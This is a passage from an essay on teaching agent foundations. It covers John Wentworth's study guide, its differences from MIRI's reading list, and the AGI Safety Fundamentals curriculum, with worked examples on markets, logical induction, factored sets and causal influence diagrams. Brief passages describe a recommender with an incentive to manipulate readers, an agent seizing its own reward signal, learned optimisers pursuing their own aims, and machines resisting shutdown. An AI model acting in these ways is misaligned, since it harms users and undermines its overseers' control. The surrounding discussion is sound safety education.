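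Wentworth's interest in cells reflects a different approach to agent foundations from MIRI's. According to the explainer *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, he starts from existing things such as markets and bacteria and asks what kinds of agent evolution, trade or training tends to select. MIRI's researchers instead list the properties they want an agent to have, then look for mathematics that satisfies them. Wentworth includes machine learning for a similar reason, as he regards current AI systems as another source of data on agency. He wants students to build such systems from scratch because he considers courses that only teach people to call ready-made software useless for theory.

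Statistical mechanics explains heat and gases by assigning probabilities to the states of molecules. Wentworth says skipping it was probably his biggest mistake in choosing undergraduate courses, because it offers another view of probability and information theory, applied to everyday situations. For example, a physicist who knows only the average energy of a gas assigns the most spread-out probabilities that fit this average. Jaynes recommended the same rule for reasoning from any incomplete information.

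In a chaotic system, small differences grow fast. If every step doubles an error, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 20 steps. Wentworth calls chaos "quite central" to his work on abstraction. The connection seems to be that most details of a chaotic system soon become useless for prediction, so a good summary can leave them out.

He introduces causality by claiming that people can deduce causes from correlations if they have more than two variables. For example, if rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn, each is correlated with wet grass but not with the other. If the three formed a chain of causes, rain and the sprinkler would normally be correlated too, so the pattern points to two separate causes of wet grass.

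One commenter objected that this requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that causal effects don't cancel out. For example, a good thermostat turns up the heating to offset cold weather, so the indoor temperature hardly changes and has almost no correlation with the heating, even though the heating warms the house. The commenter conceded that exact cancellation is very unlikely by chance, but pointed out that some processes optimise towards it. This matters for studying agents because one thing they do is keep something steady against disturbances.

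### Two economists in a bar

Wentworth hopes to take more mathematics from economics than from any other subject. He thinks it very likely that a successful theory of agency will involve something like a market. For students who want to learn market models the hard way, he sets the "N Economists Problem". N economists meet in a bar, each with some goods and a utility function, and the student must work out who has what after they finish trading. The student may make the usual assumptions that everyone is rational and knows that the others are, that each good has a single price, and that people always want more of a good but gain less from each extra unit.

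With two people, the problem is short enough to work through. Ann starts with one unit of good *x* and has utility ¾ log *x* + ¼ log *y*. Ben starts with one unit of good *y* and has utility ½ log *x* + ½ log *y*.

Let *x* cost 1 and *y* cost *p*. Ann's wealth is then 1. If she spends *s* on *x* and the rest on *y*, she does best when spending a little more on either good would add the same utility, so ¾/*s* = ¼/(1 − *s*) and *s* = ¾. People with utilities of this form always divide their spending in proportion to the coefficients, so Ben spends half of his wealth *p* on each good.

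Ann therefore buys ¾ of a unit of *x*, and Ben buys *p*/2. Together they must buy exactly the one unit available:

¾ + *p*/2 = 1, so *p* = ½

Ann spends her remaining ¼ on *y* and gets half a unit. She ends with ¾ of *x* and ½ of *y*, and Ben ends with ¼ of *x* and ½ of *y*.

A planner could reach the same result without a market. Suppose the planner maximises the sum of the two utilities, weighting each by that person's wealth, 1 for Ann and ½ for Ben:

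(¾ log *x*ₐ + ¼ log *y*ₐ) + ½ (½ log *x*ᵦ + ½ log *y*ᵦ)

The planner divides *x* three to one because its coefficients are ¾ and ¼, and divides *y* equally because both of its coefficients are ¼. An extra unit of *x* would raise the sum at a rate of 1, and an extra unit of *y* at a rate of ½. These rates are the market prices. This is why Wentworth tells students to learn convex optimization first.

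So far the market looks like a single agent maximising one utility function. But suppose Ann brings the *y* and Ben brings the *x*, while their tastes and the goods in the bar stay the same.

| | Ann brings *x*, Ben brings *y* | Ann brings *y*, Ben brings *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Price of *y* when *x* costs 1 | ½ | ⅔ |
| Ann ends with | (¾, ½) | (½, ¼) |
| Ben ends with | (¼, ½) | (½, ¾) |
| Weights for Ann and Ben | 1 and ½ | ⅔ and 1 |

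An agent with a fixed utility function over the ways of dividing these goods would choose the same division both times, but the market produces different ones because the weights depend on people's initial holdings. So a market can use its goods efficiently without acting as one agent with a fixed utility function.

That result matters if minds resemble markets. In the comments on *Study Guide*, Wentworth suggests that where a person is well described as a collection of smaller agents, economists' models could apply to that person's decisions. The person's priorities would shift whenever one part gained influence at another's expense. MIRI's reading list starts instead from the von Neumann–Morgenstern account, in which an agent has a single utility function. Soares, who wrote the list, gave a probability of about 15 per cent in the discussion of *MIRI Research Guide* that this account would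 prove inadequate.

The next step on Wentworth's path is to study dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which account for time and chance. A commenter replied that many economists, including Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, are very sceptical of these models. Wentworth answered that economists usually fit crude versions with very restrictive assumptions, and that he wanted the mathematics for describing collections of agents, not for forecasting whole economies. The commenter accepted the point about uses but still doubted the models where agents differ in important ways. Wentworth said that in his own work he usually lets agents differ in what they want and what they believe.

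### The guide beside MIRI's reading list

In the discussion of *MIRI Research Guide*, Soares said that he included the subjects readers directly needed to understand MIRI's current research. Wentworth could hardly use such a narrow rule, because he expects the obviously relevant subjects to be insufficient.

| Subject | Soares | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Jaynes | Jaynes |
| Machine learning | Andrew Ng's course | Andrew Ng's older lectures, among others |
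| Game theory | Preparation for decision theory | Two books, on unequal information and on conflict |
| Causal and graphical models | Koller and Friedman | Pearl; finds Koller and Friedman too long |
| Set theory | A basic subject | Not listed |
| Logic | A basic subject, with more for two research topics | Main concepts, without full rigour |
| Decision theory | A textbook and over a dozen papers and posts | Not listed |
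| Linear algebra | Optional | A foundation |
| Topology | Optional | Skip the introductory course |
| Category theory and type theory | Optional | Not listed |
| Convex optimization, biology, market models, control theory, chaos, statistical mechanics | Not listed | Foundations or part of the major |

The two lists share probability, game theory and some machine learning, but they prepare students for different work. Students who follow Soares's list can read proofs about agents that reason about their own programs, such as the one in the five-and-ten problem, but may never have calculated a market equilibrium. Wentworth's guide teaches that calculation, but its students will need more logic before reading MIRI's papers on self-trust. Wentworth told a commenter that understanding the core concepts of logic is important, but that proving everything carefully is "extremely tedious".

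Some of what looks new in Wentworth's guide had been on an older MIRI list. Before Soares wrote his guide, MIRI used Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, whose title uses MIRI's early term for AI that benefits humanity. When people asked what to study, Helm's short answer was mathematics and theoretical computer science, but his full list was broader. According to a comment on *MIRI Research Guide*, Soares's version dropped *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and the recommendations on algorithms, numerical analysis, functional programming and machine learning. Wentworth's guide includes all of these in some form, though its only mention of functional programming is the language LISP.

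Wentworth and Scott Garrabrant both favour breadth but recommend nearly opposite ways of getting it. Garrabrant favours taking the introductory class in every branch of mathematics. Wentworth tells students to skip introductory analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because these courses spend a lot of time on dull material and intermediate courses usually review the useful parts. Both were reporting what had worked for them, and neither had compared students who took the two routes.

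Students can also combine the lists. In *Math Upskilling Notes*, Udell (2022) drew on MIRI's old guide, Wentworth's major and a LessWrong list of the best textbooks. His notes cover Paul Halmos on set theory, Sheldon Axler on linear algebra, and Jaynes.

### Objections from readers

The advice to skip pure mathematics met the most resistance. One commenter said that analysis, algebra and topology are the fundamentals of modern mathematics, and that almost all universities teach them as advanced courses that complete a mathematics degree. Wentworth conceded that his college, Harvey Mudd, was probably unusual in teaching analysis and algebra to second- and third-year students. He changed his advice for people elsewhere to going straight to graduate mathematics courses, adding that this was not for everyone. The revised advice is harder to act on than the original, since graduate lecturers tend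 to assume students have taken the courses he tells them to skip.

Another reader defended abstract algebra because it had taught them that a symmetry is whatever stays the same under some set of operations, and how a few elements can generate a whole structure. They ranked it just after calculus and linear algebra, or perhaps after convex optimization as well. But they also thought that most branches of pure mathematics contain only a handful of widely useful concepts, which could be taught separately, and they wished for a book that collected them. These views support Wentworth's complaint about the courses but contradict his low opinion of the subject.

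One commenter argued for depth and questioned the first principle. They recommended taking one or a few small topics to an extreme, because boundaries between fields then start to look different. For example, theoretical computer scientists classify languages by how powerful a machine needs to be to read them. Someone who knows this theory well can look at a file format and estimate how easily an attacker could exploit the software that opens it, because a complicated format lets the file behave like a program. The commenter doubted that people get such insights from the basics, and worried that students who always stop there learn to ignore details. Wentworth's own experience gives the objection some support, since he read three textbooks on linear algebra and took two courses in it, then two more in linear systems, before he felt he had learned the subject well.

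Other readers named missing subjects. One suggested algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and recommended the textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Wentworth replied that he had read it early on and completely forgotten about it. In the comments on *Book Review Naïve Set Theory MIRI Course List*, a reader had noted that MIRI's older list also lacked algorithmic information theory, as well as game theory and causality, both of which Wentworth includes. His lapse shows a weakness of guides written from memory, since people forget where they learned the ideas they use every day.

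When someone asked about computational learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs, Wentworth said he had left it out on purpose. As far as he knew, it had never produced a practically useful result, though he allowed that he might just be ignorant of one. Vanessa Kosoy's reading list for infra-Bayesianism includes a textbook on that theory, so a student who wants to work on her program can't rely on his guide. The commenter who recommended Li and Vitányi also told students to read some philosophy from outside LessWrong, beginning with Derek Parfit and the best-known papers of W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett. Wentworth lists no academic philosophy, although many of the field's problems, such as what counts as an agent or a goal, are partly philosophical.

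The most practical complaint was that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time. When asked, Wentworth estimated that most of it had taken him five to six years, a year or two in high school and four in college. He didn't think students could save more than a year or two without much better study material. He also said he had covered far more ground than the vast majority of people he knew. The questioner suspected that someone studying outside college could go twice as fast, which Wentworth found plausible for some people but not most.

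The commenter who called the list too long thought that students should seek guidance from established researchers, and that a good mentor makes reading lists more or less obsolete. They compared the guide to designing one's own doctoral program, which they considered a fine idea but a bad one to attempt without peers and advisers. Unlike a list, a mentor can tell a student that an idea has already failed or that the next textbook isn't worth the time. But few newcomers can find such a mentor, and the rest still have to choose what to read.

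### The companion post

Wentworth did not want students to finish the list before attempting research. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he says nobody yet knows the right combination of background knowledge. He advises people with a broad technical education to try the problem and see how it goes, and refers high-school students and undergraduates to the study guide. He thinks most people who are ready will have a graduate-level education, though they don't need a PhD, and he never went to graduate school himself.

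Wentworth presents independence as an advantage in a field without a paradigm, meaning a shared set of methods and assumptions. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that before Newton, every author on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and responded to rival schools as much as to nature. Wentworth thinks alignment is in the same state. Independent researchers are free to choose new concepts and problems, but must spend a lot of time explaining their choices to people who don't share them. He also recommends reading other researchers' posts to learn their vocabulary and find out which strategies have already failed.

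According to Wentworth, newcomers most often go wrong by having no view of what is holding alignment back. He tells them to start by asking what the important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. He adapted these questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth thinks clear answers are nearly enough to get a grant, but not necessary, and points to a researcher in the comments who got started without aiming for a major contribution.

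The study guide's breadth becomes useful at this stage. Wentworth tells researchers to "use your Pareto frontier", meaning they should apply knowledge, or a combination of knowledge, that others in the field lack. If one researcher in 20 knows systems biology and, independently, one in 20 knows market theory, only about one in 400 knows both. Wentworth's own insights into agency came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

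The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat his guide as a standard syllabus. If every newcomer learned biology and market theory from the same list, the combination would stop being rare. Wentworth partly avoids this problem because he tells students to follow their own interests and doesn't expect anyone to cover everything. This makes the guide more useful as a list to choose from than as a course, which may be why one commenter refused to call it a guide.

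The post also covers making a living from the work. Wentworth, then 29, expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021. He had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, and each application took him about a day. He says successful applicants usually have a clear research strategy, a reference from someone the fund's managers trust, or published writing that shows they understand the problem. He expects most newcomers to depend on their writing, so he also tells students to practise explaining technical ideas. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, but he guessed that someone with the same background who already knew they wanted to enter the field would need only a few months.

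In June 2022, MIRI put a link to the post at the top of Soares's guide, as one of three places for newcomers to start. Others were more cautious about the career the post describes. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) pointed out that building skills is sometimes better than independent research, depending on a person's career goals. He had done such research alongside his PhD for about a year and had some great experiences, but he thought that results varied widely and worried that bad experiences would discourage people. A 50-year-old independent researcher, commenting on Wentworth's post, agreed that parts of alignment suit people who work alone, but told newcomers to read broadly, including outside the forum.

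Neither post comes with much evidence about the people who followed it. One reviewer had sent the companion post to several people over the previous year and found that even one concrete case made independent research feel more real to them. A second reviewer asked for an assessment from someone who had entered the field through the post, or from a grantmaker or senior researcher who had seen it influence others.

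One reader reported returning to the study guide after four years and realising, "Yup, this is what I studied". They enjoyed having a toolkit based on applied mathematics and linear algebra, and found it very useful for modelling the world. The only addition they considered extremely useful was category theory, which is optional on MIRI's list and absent from Wentworth's. They did not yet know whether any of it would help improve the world.

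## One week in a survey course: AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 to 2023

Wentworth needed five to six years to learn most of the subjects on his list, whereas students on AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) in 2022 spent about half an hour reading about agent foundations. Richard Ngo, who wrote the curriculum, wanted to give people an overview of the alignment problem and the main attempts to solve it. On this view, newcomers should learn about agent foundations briefly, as one research agenda among several, before they decide whether to study it in depth.

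The argument for a survey course is that alignment researchers agree on little. When Ngo announced a follow-up course, he warned readers not to assume a consensus on the usefulness of any research direction and encouraged them to form their own views. A survey course lets students compare several directions, whereas students who start with MIRI's reading list have already picked one, perhaps without having heard of the others. However, half an hour may not be enough to judge a subject as abstract as agent foundations.

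The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion, and the regulars kept having to explain the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later ran the course, and Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, designed it to prepare people for the group. Ngo asked himself what would have helped him most when he was starting out.

Ngo had little time to write new material, so he mostly assigned what already existed. The founder of RAISE, an earlier project to teach AI safety, had tried to create original lessons and later concluded that this was the main reason RAISE failed while AGISF succeeded. Ngo's approach worked better for machine learning, where he could assign polished videos and lectures, than for agent foundations, where he had to choose among research posts, talks and summaries of papers.

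### How the course worked

In the archived 2022 edition, Ngo set out eight weeks of reading, including an optional introduction to machine learning, followed by a project. The organisers put participants with similar backgrounds in groups of four to six. Each group met with a facilitator for 90 minutes a week. Participants needed to know some basic statistics and mathematical notation, but needed no experience of machine learning.

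Before each meeting, participants spent about two hours on the core readings and one exercise of their choice. Ngo estimated the time for each core reading and often assigned only part of a text. He added a longer list of optional readings for people who already knew the material or wanted more. The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about advanced AI, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

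After the last week of reading, participants had four weeks for a project, on which Ngo expected them to spend at least ten hours. They could train a neural network, summarise existing research or explore a question of their own. For people interested in agent foundations, he suggested Garrabrant's fixed point exercises. Anyone who chose these would spend about twenty times as long on the mathematics as on the assigned reading about agents, and would present the work to other participants at the end.

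### From edition to edition

Ngo revised the curriculum often, and the place of agent foundations in the course changed each time. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, seems to preserve a version from earlier in 2021. Its seventh week covered "other paradigms for safety work" and had three required texts. One was "Embedded Agents", the opening post of Demski and Garrabrant's sequence. The other two were about interpretability and open-ended AI, which keeps producing new behaviour without a fixed goal.

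By the end of 2021, Ngo had moved agent foundations to week 6 and dropped open-ended AI. Students spent 55 minutes reading "Embedded Agents" and "MIRI's Approach", in which Nate Soares defends the search for new mathematical frameworks, and another hour on interpretability. A year later, interpretability had its own week, and agent foundations shared week 7 with AI governance and careers.

| Edition | Position | Shared with | Core reading on agent foundations |
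|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 2021, as adapted | Week 7 | Interpretability, open-ended AI | One text of three |
| Late 2021 | Week 6 | Interpretability | 55 of 115 minutes |
| 2022 | Week 7 | Governance, careers | 25 to 30 of 105 to 110 minutes |
| 2023 | Unit 8 | Nothing, but an alternative to governance | About 100 minutes |

When Ngo cut the reading in 2022, he moved "MIRI's Approach" to the optional list. Students still read about the puzzles of embedded agents, but without a core text on why those puzzles might matter for safety, a question that "Embedded Agency" mostly does not address.

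"Risks from Learned Optimization", a related theoretical text taught outside the agent foundations week, also became optional. It covers the danger that a trained system will turn out to be an optimiser with its own aim. In late 2021, students spent 75 minutes on parts of it. In 2022, Ngo taught the same danger partly through experiments by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents trained on the right reward still learned the wrong goal.

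For the 2022 session on agent foundations, everyone read the first part of "Embedded Agents", which Ngo estimated would take 15 minutes, and then chose one of three texts about particular results, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. The results are more technical than the texts' reading times suggest.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction in 2016, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not had time to prove or refute. They imagined a market in which the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each claim every day, and these prices are its probabilities. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true and nothing if it is false.

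Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing a long series of claims at 0.30, each stating that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If one in ten is true, in no pattern that a fast program can detect, a trader can profit by selling a share in each. Over a hundred claims, it receives 30 cents per share and pays out a dollar for each of the roughly ten that are true, for a profit of about $20.

The trader needs to survive bad luck, such as three 7s in a row, which would cost it 3 × $0.70 = $2.10. So it has to keep its stakes small and wait for old claims to be settled before selling many more. If it does this, its losses stay within a fixed limit while its gains grow without limit, which Garrabrant and colleagues call exploiting the market. Their criterion for a good reasoner is that no reasonably fast trading program can exploit its prices.

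A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore can't keep charging 0.30. It can't settle on 0.05 either, because a trader could buy at that price and gain an average of 5 cents per claim. The prices have to approach 0.10. If the 7s instead appeared at exactly every tenth position, a trader could buy shares for only those positions at 10 cents and make 90 cents on each, which would force the prices of those shares towards 1. The reasoner has to learn any pattern that a fast program could profit from, and use the overall frequency where no such pattern exists.

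Garrabrant and colleagues also described an algorithm that meets the criterion. It runs through all the possible traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than a tiny amount, however the claims turn out. Because the orders and prices depend on each other, the solution is a fixed point, like the accurate self-forecasts in Garrabrant's exercises.

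This construction lets the reasoner consider claims about itself. An example is the claim "today's price for this claim is below one half". If the price were clearly below one half, the claim would be true and a trader would buy it, and if the price were clearly above, the claim would be false and a trader would sell. Over time the price of such claims approaches one half. The traders' orders must change smoothly with the price, so no trader can profit from tiny price movements around one half.

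*Week 7*, one participant's notes on the readings, lists nine properties of logical inductors, mostly by name. Convergence means that the probability an inductor assigns to each claim eventually settles. Provability induction means that an inductor comes to trust any series of theorems that a fast program can write out, even when their proofs would take far longer to find. Self-trust is a form of confidence in the inductor's own future beliefs. The list is accurate but omits the trading argument from which all these properties follow.

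The result proves that such reasoning is possible, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also sets no deadline for the price in the π example to reach 0.10, so this could take a very long time. Better probabilities also don't settle what an agent should do. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent still has to work out what would follow from an action it is nearly certain it won't take.

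### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, offer an alternative to Judea Pearl's usual framework for causality, in which arrows between variables show what affects what. If two variables are correlated and nothing else is known, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. In his study guide, Wentworth taught that causes can be deduced from correlations among three or more variables. Garrabrant pointed out that a third variable can be defined from the first two.

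Suppose a machine sends a stream of 0s and 1s down a noisy line. *X* is the digit at one end and *Y* the digit at the other, but the observer doesn't know which end is the sender's. The new variable is "*X* xor *Y*", which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The observer records these frequencies:

| *X* | *Y* | *X* xor *Y* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
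| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |

When *X* is 0, the digits differ with probability 0.08/0.80, or 10 per cent. When *X* is 1, they differ with probability 0.02/0.20, also 10 per cent. So *X* is independent of whether the digits differ. *Y* is not independent of it, because the digits differ about 31 per cent of the time when *Y* is 1 (0.08/0.26) and less than 3 per cent of the time when *Y* is 0 (0.02/0.74).

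These numbers fit a simple explanation in which *X* came before *Y*. The sender picked *X*, and the line separately flipped one digit in ten to produce *Y*. If *Y* had come first, the line would have had to flip the 1s it received from *Y* much more often than the 0s, by exactly the amount that makes the errors look unrelated to *X*.

Garrabrant made this precise by treating the four rows as a set of possible worlds and asking how to break the set into factors. Each factor divides the worlds into groups, and choosing one group from each factor must leave exactly one world. *X* and "*X* xor *Y*" work as a pair of factors, because knowing both fixes *Y*. So do *X* with *Y* and *Y* with "*X* xor *Y*", but factors are supposed to be independent, and in the table neither of those pairs is. The only other possibility is a single factor that puts each world in its own group, which would leave the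 independence of *X* unexplained.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of *X* contains only *X*, and the history of *Y* contains *X* and "*X* xor *Y*". Garrabrant says one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so *X* comes before *Y*. He infers this order in time from a table with no dates, without being told in advance which variables are basic.

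The inference assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. It would also fail in the important special case where the sender used 0 and 1 equally often, because *Y* would then be independent of the errors too, and the observer could no longer tell which end was the sender's. Ngo described the theory, fairly, as an attempt to supersede Pearl's framework. His students read only two short parts of Garrabrant's talk, one on Pearl's approach and one on how to improve on it.

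### Causal influence diagrams

The last option came from Tom Everitt of DeepMind and his colleagues. A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that contains the agent's decision, the quantity the agent tries to maximise (its utility), and other facts about the world. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses, and all other arrows show that one item affects another.

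Consider a program that picks posts for a reader and earns a point for every click. The posts can change the reader's opinions, and those opinions affect which later posts the reader clicks on. The graph therefore includes this path:

post shown → reader's later opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. The reader's later opinions are on such a path, so the program may have a reason to change them. The reader's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the decision to them, so the program can't gain by trying to control them.

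Suppose the program chooses between a balanced post and an angry one. The angry post gets fewer clicks today but makes the reader more excitable tomorrow. The last column shows how many clicks a separate model predicts for tomorrow, based on the reader's original opinions.

| | Clicks today | Actual clicks tomorrow | Predicted clicks tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced post | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Angry post | 5 | 9 | 6 |

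If the program earns points for actual clicks, the angry post beats the balanced one 14 to 12. The balanced post wins 12 to 11 when designers award tomorrow's points for predicted clicks instead. In the new graph, the reader's later opinions no longer affect the utility, so the program earns nothing by changing them.

The designers have removed the program's reward for changing opinions, but it could still change them by accident. The method also depends on a correct graph, since a missing arrow could hide an important incentive. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether it exists in a given case depends on the numbers. Still, this was the option closest to the machine learning that students had just spent six weeks reading about, since Everitt and colleagues were studying the incentives of systems trained by reward.

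### The real world and a POMDP

One of the week's exercises was to explain how the real world differs from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that can't see everything. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions and fixed rules. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and the agent earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that only the current state and action matter, not how the world got there.

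The agent never sees the state. It receives an observation *o* with probability *O*(*o* | *s*′), and keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for each state it might be in. After each step it updates these beliefs, then rescales them to add up to 1:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

For example, a cleaning robot starts with a 50 per cent belief that a room is dirty, and has a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the sensor reads "dirty", that belief rises to 80 per cent. If the room doesn't change and a second, independent reading agrees, it rises to about 94 per cent.

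A good answer to the exercise starts with the boundary around the agent. The robot in the model affects the room only through its listed actions and learns about it only through its sensor. A real robot also warms the room, wears out the carpet and can be unplugged. Its memory is a physical object that someone could damage or rewrite. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the agent in the model is cleanly separate from its environment.

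Another difference is that a real agent is smaller than its world. The update formula sums over every possible state, so a robot using it in the real world would need enough memory to represent the whole world, including that memory. The model also assumes that thinking takes no time. The state changes only when the agent acts, and the best plan already follows from the rules, so the agent has no reason to wonder what it would conclude after more thought. Real agents have limited time to think, so they need something like logical induction.

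The environment in a POMDP also responds only to the agent's actions, not to what kind of agent it is. "Embedded Agency" gives the example of an interviewer who reads a job applicant's program. Modelling that interviewer would require the next state to depend on the agent's whole policy, which the standard rules don't allow.

Finally, the reward in a POMDP comes from outside the agent and is correct by definition. In a real machine, the reward is a signal in a circuit or a number in a file, and the agent may be able to seize control of it, as with the reward button in "Embedded Agency".

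Someone could defend the model by adding the robot's memory, wiring and reward circuit to the state, so that the model describes everything that happens to the robot. But if the robot's program is also part of the state, physics already determines what the robot does next, and no separate agent is left to choose an action. The larger model is useful to an engineer watching from outside, but it doesn't give the robot a way to reason.

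In the full-text version of *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant warn readers that their four features of an embedded agent overlap and should not be treated as separate categories. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, and a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which make it harder to distinguish the agent's own actions from outside events.

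Participants could easily skip all this, because Ngo set three exercises for the week and asked participants to do only one. The other two were about cooperation and how humanity has handled large risks. The 2021 reading list marked the POMDP question as suitable for people who already knew the framework. Ngo later removed that label, but newcomers still had reason to choose an easier exercise.

### Ngo's note on deep learning

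In his notes for the week, Ngo told students that agent foundations is less closely connected to existing systems than the approaches they had already studied. He added, without giving his own view, that people disagree a lot about how relevant it is to systems built by deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind modern AI.

One of his discussion prompts asked groups for the best examples of scientists finding mathematics that let them understand something that had confused them, preferably outside physics, and how optimistic these examples should make people about agent foundations. Claude Shannon's theory of information would be a good example. Before 1948, engineers had no general measure of how much information a message contained. Shannon gave them one, along with a limit on how fast any channel could carry information.

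The prompt is less balanced than it looks because it covers only successes. A group could list ten of them without learning how often such searches fail. Students would also need to think of failed attempts, which are harder to remember because nobody teaches them.

If the group divided its 90 minutes equally among agent foundations, governance and careers, it had half an hour for each. Participants might have read about different results, since each could choose one of three. Explaining their results to each other could help, but five or six minutes per person is short for an argument about traders or factored sets.

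### A full unit in 2023

By 2023 BlueDot Impact, a company that grew out of the Cambridge group, was running the course. It gave agent foundations a whole unit but made the unit optional. According to the facilitator who wrote *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, groups studied governance in week 7 by default and could choose agent foundations instead. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* lists seven core readings, which take an hour and 40 minutes:

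- "What is AIXI?", by Marcus Hutter, on his model of an ideal learner.
- "Embedded Agents", by Demski and Garrabrant.
- "Logical decision theory", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, on choosing as if one were setting the output of every copy of one's own decision procedure.
- A blog post by Soares introducing logical induction.
- "Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams", by Everitt and colleagues.
- "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks", by Victoria Krakovna, on rewarding an agent for leaving the world in a state where other tasks are still possible.
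- "Cooperation, Conflict and Transformative AI", by Jesse Clifton, on how powerful AI systems could fail to cooperate.

The unit was better organised than the 2022 session. Students read about AIXI first, so they knew the idealised agent before "Embedded Agents" criticised it. They read about both logical induction and causal influence diagrams instead of choosing one. Yudkowsky's text introduced decision theory, which had been only an optional topic the year before. The unit dropped finite factored sets, and Soares's defence of the research remained optional.

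The order also encourages students to see AIXI as a failed first attempt, a view some researchers dispute. The sequence *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that the theory of AIXI should be the field's central framework. It says researchers have mostly described AIXI's limits informally and should state them rigorously within the theory, where many might be fixed or turn out not to matter in practice.

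Clifton's text shows how loosely the organisers defined the field. In 2022 Ngo had assigned it as a governance reading, because Clifton writes about arms races and bargaining between powerful groups. It also fits agent foundations, since Clifton asks, for example, what happens if an AI system can make a promise it cannot break. Two people who would rather share something than fight over it may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Agents that could read each other's programs might avoid this problem, or they might race to commit first and make threats that neither could take back.

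BlueDot Impact lists 100 minutes for the new agent foundations unit, almost exactly the average for the seven earlier units. Groups that chose it gave the topic about as much time as any other, and about three and a half times as much as in 2022, but groups that accepted the default read nothing about it.

One facilitator took the course in 2021 and taught it in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the facilitator preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations. This shows that some newcomers wanted the theory even when it meant giving up the standard unit, though one group is too few to tell how common that choice was. Groups lost this option in 2024, when BlueDot Impact moved agent foundations to a page of topics the course did not cover.

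### Alignment 201

The survey course was meant to leave some people wanting more, and Ngo wrote a second curriculum, Alignment 201, for them. It ran for nine weeks. For two of them, students chose a track in agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers). They then spent two weeks on a literature review or a research proposal.

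BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* lists four core readings for the agent foundations track: all of "Embedded Agency", the blog post on logical induction, Garrabrant's talk on finite factored sets and Adam Shimi's overview, "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped". These take two hours and 50 minutes, while BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* gives an hour and 20 minutes for the track on eliciting latent knowledge.

The optional readings add a more formal introduction to infra-Bayesianism and Wentworth's program of "selection theorems", results about what kinds of agent tend to emerge. The track is closer to MIRI's research than the survey had been, and it leaves out causal influence diagrams, the option with the clearest link to trained systems.

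Alignment 201's prerequisites, however, were mostly in machine learning. Ngo expected students to have finished the first course and to have taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or to have equivalent knowledge. He advised most people who planned to work on alignment to get considerably more experience of machine learning before reading the whole curriculum. That preparation makes sense for most of the course, but it helps less with infra-Bayesianism, which needs measure theory, or with the proofs behind logical induction, which need some logic. A student could meet every requirement without having taken a course in either subject.

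### The "Alignment Express" textbook

Other teachers adapted the course to their own views of the subject. EffiSciences, a French organisation that teaches AI safety, produced a textbook called "AISF Alignment Express", which introduced different agent foundations concepts from those in BlueDot's unit. It also made agent foundations an alternative to interpretability, where BlueDot had made it an alternative to governance. This is a harder choice for anyone interested in technical research, because a student who picks agent foundations may finish the course without having read about the internals of trained models. BlueDot's students read about them whichever option they chose.

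The book did give teachers a single text to work from. A reading group on AI alignment and rationality preferred it to the original course because it was more structured and had everything in one place. The group spent about half an hour reading the book's ninth chapter, on agent foundations, and discussing the definitions. They then listened to Yudkowsky's talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start" for a gentler introduction.

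## Introductory courses without agent foundations, 2024 to 2026

BlueDot Impact ran its alignment course in March 2023 and next in March 2024, by which time it had removed agent foundations. The introductory courses run by student groups in Toronto and at MIT have no unit on it either. These courses still cover some of the worries behind MIRI's research, such as why a machine might resist shutdown, but not the theory of agents. The reasoning is that newcomers should first learn how people train, test and monitor existing AI systems, and can study the theory later.

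### The case for leaving it out

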